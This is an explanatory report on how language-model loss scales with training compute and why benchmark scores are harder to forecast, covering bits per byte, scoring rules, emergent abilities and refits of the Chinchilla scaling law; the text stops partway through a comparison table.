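# Predicting benchmark scores and predicting loss from training compute

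## What loss, training compute and benchmark scores measure

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Developers train it on a large amount of text, and the amount of arithmetic this takes is called training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the average prediction error, known as the loss, falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore often forecast the loss of a large training run from a few small ones.

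People who use or regulate these models mostly want to know whether a model can pass an exam, repair a program or prove a theorem. Benchmarks measure such abilities with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking them. Benchmark scores tend to rise with compute, but less regularly than loss falls. Outsiders who compare models from several companies also usually don't know how each one was trained.

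### From text to a trained model

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. All of them come from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their 96 gigabytes of web pages held 16.2 billion words and came to 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word and a little over 4 bytes per token. (A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an unaccented English letter takes one.)

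Pretraining is the long first phase of training. At each position in the text, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability of the token that came next. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training then fine-tunes the model on example answers and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check. Raschka (2026) summarizes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training gives access to it, and the harness (the software and tools around the model) puts it to use.

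Post-training can raise benchmark scores substantially without further pretraining, and scaling laws for pretraining have no term for its effect. Microsoft AI (2026), in its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, plots scores on competition mathematics, programming problems and software repair during reinforcement learning, and describes the increases as log-linear over many thousands of steps.

The data mixture is the set of sources for the training text and the proportion drawn from each. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, on text that was 45% from their own web collection, 30% from books, 10% from a second web collection, 10% from news, 4% from computer code and 1% from Wikipedia. They chose these proportions rather than matching them to the sizes of the sources, so the run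 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered only about a fifth of the news.

### Loss and perplexity

For a text of T tokens, t₁ to t_T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the actual token at position i, after processing everything before it. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Cross-entropy and log-perplexity are other names for the same quantity.

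Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model starts from "I". The probabilities here are invented.

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 2.30 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^2.30, or about 10. The model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of about 10.8. A loss of zero would require a probability of 1 for every actual token, which can't be achieved on ordinary text because "I really like" could have continued in many ways.

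A small drop in loss can make a large difference over a whole document. If loss falls by 0.1 nats per token, the probability the model gives to the actual next token rises by about 10% (in the geometric mean), and these increases multiply across the document.

Developers normally measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training so that a model cannot score well by memorising it. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues instead used the smoothed loss on the training text. They argued that this served equally well because they had more text than the runs used, so the model was almost always seeing the text for the first time.

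A loss figure depends on both the model and the text it is measured on. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's base models on the company's internal codebase, so they can't be compared with losses on web pages. Loss also depends on how long documents are handled. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual practice of cutting a long text into separate windows favours models with longer windows, because they make fewer of their predictions with little context.

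### Bits per byte

Loss per token has an awkward denominator. A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer tokens leaves more to predict in each one, so the loss per token goes up even if the predictions are exactly as good. The remedy rests on an observation that Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models*, state plainly: the information in a text is the same however one segments it. Tokens times bits per token must equal bytes times bits per byte. The total loss over a text is T × L nats; dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) turns nats into bits, and dividing by the number of bytes B gives

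bits per byte = (T/B) × L / ln 2

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token. Its loss is then 2.0 / (4 × 0.693), or about 0.72 bits per byte. A second model predicts the same text equally well, but its tokenizer averages 4.5 bytes per token, so its loss is 0.72 × 4.5 × 0.693, or about 2.25 nats per token. The second model's loss per token is higher only because its tokens are longer on average.

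The ratio of tokens to bytes varies with the text, so it must be measured on the test text. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) found 0.293 tokens per byte when they applied the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 to the Pile, a public collection of 22 text sources. That is 3.4 bytes per token, compared with more than 4 for the same tokenizer on the web pages of Kaplan and colleagues. Bits per byte still depends heavily on the text. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla at 0.337 on the code in the Pile and at 1.111 on its mathematics problems.

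Converting loss to bits per byte is now routine. *Byte Language Models* (2026) does this for 18,523 held-out documents that the developers of the open model OLMo 3 had used for validation. Laboratories can skip the conversion only in special cases. Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman, quoted in the newsletter thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said his company's loss was directly comparable with OpenAI's because both use the same tokenizer and OpenAI had given Microsoft access to its test text. He expected other comparisons to need bits per byte.

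*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte is not entirely independent of the tokenizer, although many papers say it is. It considers an untrained model that gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability, so each token takes log₂V bits. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, bits per byte is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Vocabulary size affects the score even without training because tokenizers build their vocabularies from frequent sequences of letters, so even choosing tokens uniformly at random favours ordinary text.

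Provably, no metric can have all three of these desirable properties: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models get the same score. Bits per byte has the first two, which seem the right ones to keep when comparing finished models, provided the result is treated as a property of the tokenizer and model together.

### Training compute

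Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses. The standard approximation is

C = 6ND

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 as follows. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, 4N. That gives 6N per token, and the run repeats it for D tokens. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, C is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

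Hoffmann and colleagues checked the approximation by counting the operations one by one for six models of up to 6.8 billion parameters, and their counts were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The approximation is less accurate for Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For that model, 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations, while the published counts are 5.76 × 10²³ and, by the more careful method, 6.3 × 10²³.

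Authors also disagree about which parameters N includes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers that the network works on, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) counts only the parameters in the model's linear layers. The choice matters most for the small models that forecasters extrapolate from, because embeddings make up a large share of their parameters.

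Compute alone does not fix the loss. Chinchilla and Gopher had roughly the same compute budget, split differently between parameters and tokens, and Chinchilla had the lower bits per byte on every part of the Pile that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. (Not all of that comes from the split, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and a slightly different data mixture.)

### The general form of a loss scaling law

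Most current work describes loss with the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here B is a fitted constant, no longer the number of bytes. E is the entropy of the text, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next. A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for having trained on only D tokens, for a limited number of steps. Researchers fit the five constants A, B, E, a and b to the measured losses of many models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text. The exponents are well below 1 (Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.34 and 0.28), so each further reduction in loss requires a much larger increase in parameters or tokens than the one before.

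Choosing the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed C = 6ND turns this formula into a curve in compute alone. At the best split, both penalties shrink in proportion to 1/C^c, where c = ab/(a + b), so the law becomes L = E + k/C^c for some constant k. A model with any other split lies above this curve. Developers often choose such a split on purpose, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run.

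E may be inaccurate, because it is a fitted number and nobody has measured the entropy of the text independently. OpenAI lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, because progress in loss will seem to slow near the floor even if the remaining small gains bring large gains in ability.

### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right under a particular evaluation procedure, and it depends on that procedure much more than newcomers expect. For example, a multiple-choice question might ask which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the lungs. One standard procedure lists four options under letters and compares the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D". Another shows the model only the question and compares the probabilities of the full answers, such as "breathing mask"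 and "safety goggles".

Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used evaluation library, tested the same base models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using either full answers or answer letters. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with full answers and 81.3% with letters, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. The gap between Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B was 10 points with full answers and 46 with letters.

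Apart from pretraining compute, then, a score depends on at least the following:

- The data mixture. Gao and colleagues found that models the size of GPT-2 did better on downstream tests after training on the Pile than after training on ordinary web text.
- Post-training, as in the Microsoft example.
- The prompt, the number of worked examples in it, the tools available, the number of attempts, and how many tokens the model may produce before it answers. OpenAI notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do and leaves its perplexity unchanged.
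- The scoring rule and the way of averaging. On MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects, averaging over questions instead of over subjects shifts the result by several percentage points, according to Biderman and colleagues.
- Contamination, where benchmark questions or answers have got into the training data, and training on the test task, where developers use material that resembles the questions without containing them.
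- Luck. The 95% interval on the ARC-Challenge figures above is between 2 and 3 points either way.

Loss can also change without accuracy changing, even when both are measured on the same answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct multiple-choice answer into the parts due to replying with one of the options at all, picking the right option, and wording it. Accuracy depends only on the second part. They also took 85 versions of one network, which other researchers had trained on the same documents with different tokenizers, and compared their bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks with their scores. The correlations ranged from −0.30 on school mathematics to +0.02 on grammar, whereas a strong link would give a correlation close to −1. But these models were all of similar size, and their scores differed by little more than the noise between repeated runs. The result is a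 reason not to read much into small differences in loss, but it has no bearing on the large falls that come with a hundred times more compute.

### Forecasting within a recipe and comparing across laboratories

Asking whether loss or benchmark scores are "predictable" may mean either of two questions. The first is whether a developer can forecast a quantity within a single recipe, by training a series of small models with the same architecture, tokenizer, data mixture and optimizer settings, then extrapolating to a large one. The fitted constants include the effects of everything held fixed, so they don't need to apply to other recipes. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their own constants depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and "do not have a fundamental meaning", but this doesn't make forecasts within the same recipe less accurate.

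The constants change from one developer to the next, which makes it harder to compare a quantity across laboratories or forecast it for a laboratory whose recipe is secret. These changes are partly regular. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of models with the same N and D on different datasets and found that a simple curve relates the two losses, L₁ = K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁, where E₀ and E₁ are the floors for the two datasets. But K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72 depending on the pair, and to find it they had to train models on both datasets, which an outsider cannot do with a competitor's private data. Often an outsider cannot even measure the loss, since many companies sell access to their models without showing the token probabilities. Benchmark scores are easier to obtain, because anyone with access can put the same questions to two models, but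 explaining or forecasting a difference in scores requires knowledge of the data and post-training that the companies keep private.

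## How a smooth fall in loss can produce an uneven rise in scores

Even a developer who knew the exact loss of its next model would have to convert that loss into a benchmark score, and scoring rules don't respond evenly to better predictions. Some of the irregularity in scores therefore comes from the arithmetic of scoring, which anyone can work out without training a model.

### Answers that must be right in full

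Many benchmarks give credit only if the model's whole answer matches the reference answer, a rule known as exact match. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, describe its effect with a simple formula. If a model gives probability p to each correct token, and mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting all n tokens right is pⁿ. For an answer of ten tokens:

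| Probability of each correct token | Loss per answer token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Chance that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

From the first row to the second, loss falls by almost half a nat and the score rises by 11 points. Loss then falls by only a quarter as much, but the score rises by 24 points. If a forecaster's small models are all near the first row, their scores show almost no trend to extrapolate, even though the number of wrong tokens is already falling steadily. Longer answers make this worse. When p is 0.90, the chance of a perfect answer is 59% for 5 tokens and 0.5% for 50.

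Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede that tokens are not independent. If mistakes cluster in the same answers, exact-match scores are higher than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, a model that gets nine answers in ten completely right and the tenth completely wrong has 90% of its tokens right, but it scores 90% instead of the 35% the formula gives. So the shape of the curve depends on how mistakes are distributed across answers, which average loss does not measure.

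The loss in the table also differs from the loss that scaling laws forecast. It covers only the answer tokens, whereas pretraining loss is an average over every token in every document. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that losses differ from document to document, and that if the training text contains nothing like the question, the loss on the answer may also depend on other things, such as model size.

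### Multiple choice and the probability of wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests don't require a long run of correct tokens, but their scores depend on the probabilities of the wrong options, which the loss on the correct option doesn't include. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the steps from that loss to the score. The exponential of minus the loss is the correct option's probability among everything the model could have written next. Dividing this by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share among the choices. The model gets the mark if that share is the largest, and gets nothing otherwise.

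Here are invented probabilities for three models of increasing size on one question with four options.

| Model | Correct option | Wrong options | Share of correct option | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.04 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 57% | 1 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.15, 0.02, 0.01 | 36% | 0 |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.12, 0.02, 0.01 | 67% | 1 |

The loss on the correct option falls with each larger model, from 3.2 nats to 2.3 to 1.2. The small and large models get the question right, but the medium model gets it wrong because it gives a high probability to one wrong option.

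Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models, including Pythia and OLMo, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between a model's training compute and its score. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities did not affect rank correlations, because it leaves the order of the models unchanged. Dividing the correct option's probability by the total for the listed options cut the proportion of questions above 0.75 to 40%. Marking answers only as right or wrong lowered the correlations again. The scoring methods ranked in the same order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that they checked.

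Dividing the correct option's probability by the total for all the options makes scores harder to predict, because the result then also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a correct option with a probability of 0.4. If the other three options split the remaining 0.6 equally, the model answers correctly, but if one of them has all of it, the model answers incorrectly. With four options, the model is always right when the correct option's share is above one half and always wrong when it is below one quarter. In between, the outcome depends on how the rest is split among the wrong options.

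As training compute increases, the probabilities of both correct and incorrect options tend to rise, since both are more plausible continuations than most other text. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes a question's score only if one of them was nearly as probable as the correct answer. The average probability of wrong options over a benchmark therefore isn't enough to calculate the model's accuracy. A forecaster would need to extrapolate a trend for each option of each question, and it is still unclear whether anyone can do this accurately.

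The argument is sound, but the measurements are all for single questions. A benchmark's average can rise fairly steadily while answers to individual questions switch between right and wrong, and the correlations don't measure how uneven the average is. A question can also have a low correlation when its result is easy to predict, such as when nearly every model in the family gets it right.

### How an error in loss grows on an S-shaped curve

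Accuracy on a multiple-choice test starts near the level of guessing and cannot rise above 100%, so forecasters often draw an S-shaped curve between the two. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, describe this logistic curve as widely used for converting loss into accuracy. An example for four options, with invented constants, is

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(20(L − L₀)))

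where L is the loss and L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The last column below gives the approximate error in accuracy if the forecast of L is wrong by 0.02 nats.

| Loss relative to L₀ (nats) | Accuracy | Effect of an error of 0.02 nats |
|---|---|---|
| +0.20 | 26.3% | 0.5 points |
| +0.10 | 33.9% | 3 points |
| 0 | 62.5% | 7.5 points |
| −0.10 | 91.1% | 3 points |
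| −0.20 | 98.7% | 0.5 points |

For a model with a loss of about 2 nats, an error of 0.02 nats is 1%, which most people would consider an excellent forecast. In the middle of the curve, that error shifts the predicted score by 7.5 points. The curve's steepest slope equals its height times the steepness constant, divided by four, which here is 0.75 × 20 / 4, or 3.75 per nat. The same loss forecast may therefore be good enough for a benchmark that the model has nearly mastered or can barely begin to solve, but poor for one on which its score is about halfway between guessing and perfect.

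The constants are also hard to estimate because they have to come from small models, which are usually near the bottom of the curve. There the formula is almost a pure exponential, and very different curves look alike. For example, a second curve might level off at 62.5% instead of 100% and have its midpoint at a loss 0.035 nats higher. The two curves would differ by about 0.02 percentage points at 0.20 nats above L₀, far too little to detect, but by 37.5 points at low loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) lists S-shaped "breakthrough" curves among the forms that are difficult to extrapolate.

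Even a perfect forecast of loss leaves some error in the predicted scores. Hu and colleagues fitted a logistic curve for each of 66 tasks to published training runs, then used the curves to predict accuracy from the true average loss of other runs. The predictions missed the actual accuracy by 3.56 points on average. Errors were about four times as large for model families with different training data, sizes and architectures as for a rerun with a new random seed (the number that determines a model's starting parameters and other chance details of training).

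Scores may rise unevenly partly because two models with the same average loss can have different losses on individual tokens. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast accuracy from 256,000 separate token probabilities and the scores from earlier in the same training run. It did better than a version that received average probabilities in place of the separate ones.

### Noise from a limited number of questions

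Even a correct forecast of a model's underlying ability can miss its measured score, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

On a test of 198 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the usual 95% interval extends about 7 points either way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. For the test sets that Du and colleagues used, the standard error at 50% is about 1.4 points for GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems, and 0.4 points for MMLU, which has 14,042 questions.

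Loss is averaged over far more items than a benchmark score is. If the losses on single tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard error of the average would be 0.006 nats for the 256,000 tokens that Hu and colleagues used, and about 0.0001 nats for the 660 million tokens that Kaplan and colleagues held out. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the true errors are larger, but even errors several times larger would still be small.

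Noise does the most harm near the bottom of the S-curve, where forecasters most need precision. In the invented example, a model at 0.20 nats above L₀ scores 26.3%, just 1.3 points better than guessing. A test would need about 4,100 questions for that difference to be twice the standard error. On a 198-question test, this model would look no different from one that guesses.

Exact match has a similar problem at zero. The model in the first row of the ten-token table gets about one answer in a thousand right, so on a test of 100 questions it would score zero nine times out of ten. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family by generating more problems for two arithmetic tasks. With enough problems, every model in the family scored above chance, including those that had appeared unable to do the tasks.

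### The dispute over emergent abilities

These effects are central to an argument about whether language models acquire some abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted the ability. The paper collects dozens of examples from models of the time. GPT-3's score on a set of short arithmetic problems stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then rose sharply. On MMLU, models with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

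Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the major change in architecture that they had proposed. Extrapolating GPT-3's flat scores would have led to the wrong prediction that more compute would not help.

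Wei and colleagues already knew that scoring rules might explain some of the sudden jumps in scores. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that it fell even among small models whose scores were close to random. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get every part of a long answer right. The explanation also gave no way to predict the scale at which a score would start to rise.

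Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo went much further and argued that the researcher's choice of metric produces the jumps. GPT-3's performance on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model sizes when they scored it by exact match, but improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the answer. Exact match and right-or-wrong scoring of multiple-choice questions accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, though this share would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. They also took multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump, and found that the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, added up over the options. They even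 produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of it, by choosing a strict enough metric.

This is strong evidence that a sharp rise in a score need not reflect a sharp change in the model, but it doesn't make the score easier to forecast. A smooth edit distance helps people who want to know whether a model can add correctly only if they can accurately convert it into the rate of correct sums. In their later work on multiple choice, Schaeffer and colleagues found that using the Brier score hardly restored the link with compute, because it still depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options.

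Other researchers dispute that smoother metrics always remove the jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes a claim of emergence as stronger if it survives changes to the metric, the prompt and the mix of easy and hard questions. Du and colleagues tried changing the metric on their own models. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters with the same data mixture, tokenizer and architecture, and tested them on twelve benchmarks in English and Chinese. Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores. On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam set named C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages), scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to climb.

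Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, and the turning point remained. The Brier score improved before the turning point, but they argue that this improvement does not show an ability. On four-option questions, a model that always answers "A" with complete confidence has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% has a better score of 0.75, although neither model's output depends on the question. They therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and suspect that most of the smooth improvement in earlier Brier results occurred at scores worse than this kind of baseline. They make a similar objection to using the loss on the correct option alone, because the loss on wrong options may fall along with it.

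The arithmetic of the baseline argument seems right to me, but an ordinary S-curve also has a flat stretch followed by a climb.

C-Eval has 1,346 questions, so the standard error for a score near 25% is 1.2 points, and a slow initial rise in scores would be hard to distinguish from no rise. The loss threshold of 2.2 also applies only to one corpus and one tokenizer, so an outsider can't use another company's published loss to check whether that company's model has passed it.

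Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a different explanation, based on chance. Researchers usually train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, successes and failures. A series with one model per size could therefore show a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds. The share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with size, and some models succeeded well below the size where success became typical.

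Replacing exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, did not remove the two clusters. This is evidence against the view that jumps come only from thresholds in the metric, and against the idea that an ability becomes available at the model size where the jump appears.

The researchers found the same pattern in the 500-million-parameter language model Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset its last layers to random values and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 10% practice questions, the models' scores formed two clusters. One was close to zero because those models failed to answer in the required format, and the other was at 25% or more. Loss on the MMLU answers also formed clusters, but the runs' ordinary training loss had a single,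 nearly symmetrical peak. A forecast of training loss could therefore be accurate for all of these models without showing which cluster each model would fall into. However, the experiment was very different from a full pretraining run, and the clusters largely reflect whether a small, partly reset model relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

The formulas alone can't show how often real benchmarks are this hard to predict, because they can also produce smooth curves. Suppose each question in a benchmark has a steep S-curve, but the midpoints are spread evenly over a full nat of loss. Average accuracy then rises in nearly a straight line, and an error of 0.02 nats in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by about 1.5 points instead of 7.5. Researchers have to train and test models to find out whether a benchmark's questions are spread out like this, as Lourie and colleagues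 did when they found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of 46 tasks.

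## Controlled training runs that measure loss

Developers obtain a loss law by training many models that differ only in size and amount of training text, fitting a formula to their losses, and testing the formula on a run larger than any used in the fit.

### The Chinchilla experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways:

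- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time. At 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss.
- They set nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and spent each one on models of many sizes, with less text for the larger models. For each budget, loss plotted against size formed a valley, and the bottom of the valley was the best size.
- They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b to the final losses of all these runs.

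"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fitted its formula with a limit on the influence of runs that lay far from the curve. With a looser limit, the formula followed the smallest runs too closely and gave poor predictions for larger runs left out of the fit. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalty for limited parameters is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or 0.083 nats. The penalty for limited data is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or 0.163 nats. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a forecast of about 1.94 nats. Ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, would allow √10 times as many of each, about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. With these constants, the penalties would fall to 0.056 and 0.118 nats and the forecast to about 1.86, a reduction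 of only about 4%.

The Chinchilla run mainly tested how to divide compute between model size and training data. For Gopher's budget, the three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, at the top of that range, beat Gopher. A smaller test was cleaner because its two models had the same ratio of depth to width and the same training settings. With 10²¹ FLOP each, a model of 2.80 billion parameters, close to the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, reached a lower final loss than one of 4.74 billion, close to the best size under Kaplan's law. But the largest of the nine budgets was only about a two-hundredth of Chinchilla's compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues had no comparable runs in between.

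### Errors in the published constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to reproduce the formula without the original measurements. The Chinchilla paper contains a scatter plot where each point's position shows a run's size and compute, and its colour shows the loss. They extracted the positions and colours from the image file and recovered 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five runs that had very little text for their size and unusually high losses, then refitted the formula to the other 240.

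The published constants fitted these points badly for two reasons. First, they were rounded. Shortening the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data penalty by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens. Second, the original fitting program stopped before it found the best constants, because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper gave an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that links the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would take about 600,000 training runs.

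Their own constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The two sets of constants give the forecasts below, in nats.

| Model | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion, 1.4 trillion) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute (221 billion, 4.4 trillion) | 1.86 | 1.92 |
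| Unlimited parameters and data | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The refit raises the Chinchilla forecast by 0.037 nats, or about 2%. That is a small change in loss, but it would lower the predicted score by about 13 points in the middle of the steep S-curve from the invented four-option test. The gap between the forecasts from the two sets of constants also grows with scale. Without the rounding, the original constants would have given 1.92 for Chinchilla, so the rounding error happened to offset part of the fitting error.

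The individual constants are much less certain than the forecasts they produce. The refitted B has a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five odd runs back, B rose to 12,530, b to 0.452 and E to 1.89, but the forecast for Chinchilla rises only to about 2.01, because the increases in B and b mostly offset each other at the scales where there are data. Still, including those five runs, out of 245, changes the forecast about as much as correcting the published fit does.

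The refit also resolved a contradiction between the three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used. At Chinchilla's scale, the published formula implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The refitted formula also gives about 20. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, however, any ratio from 4 to 40 is consistent with the data.

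### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues had found that as training compute C increases, the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the number of tokens to C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use roughly 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents close to 0.5 for both. Developers had followed the earlier advice and so used compute inefficiently. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of that size should be trained on 3.7 trillion.

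Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from near zero (warmup) and then lower it gradually (decay), which reduces the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run and measured losses partway through it. By then the learning rate had hardly fallen, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

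Later experiments showed that this was a minor cause. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed over 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on two sets of web text. They began by imitating Kaplan's method, then changed it piece by piece and recalculated the exponent for model size.

| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
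|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
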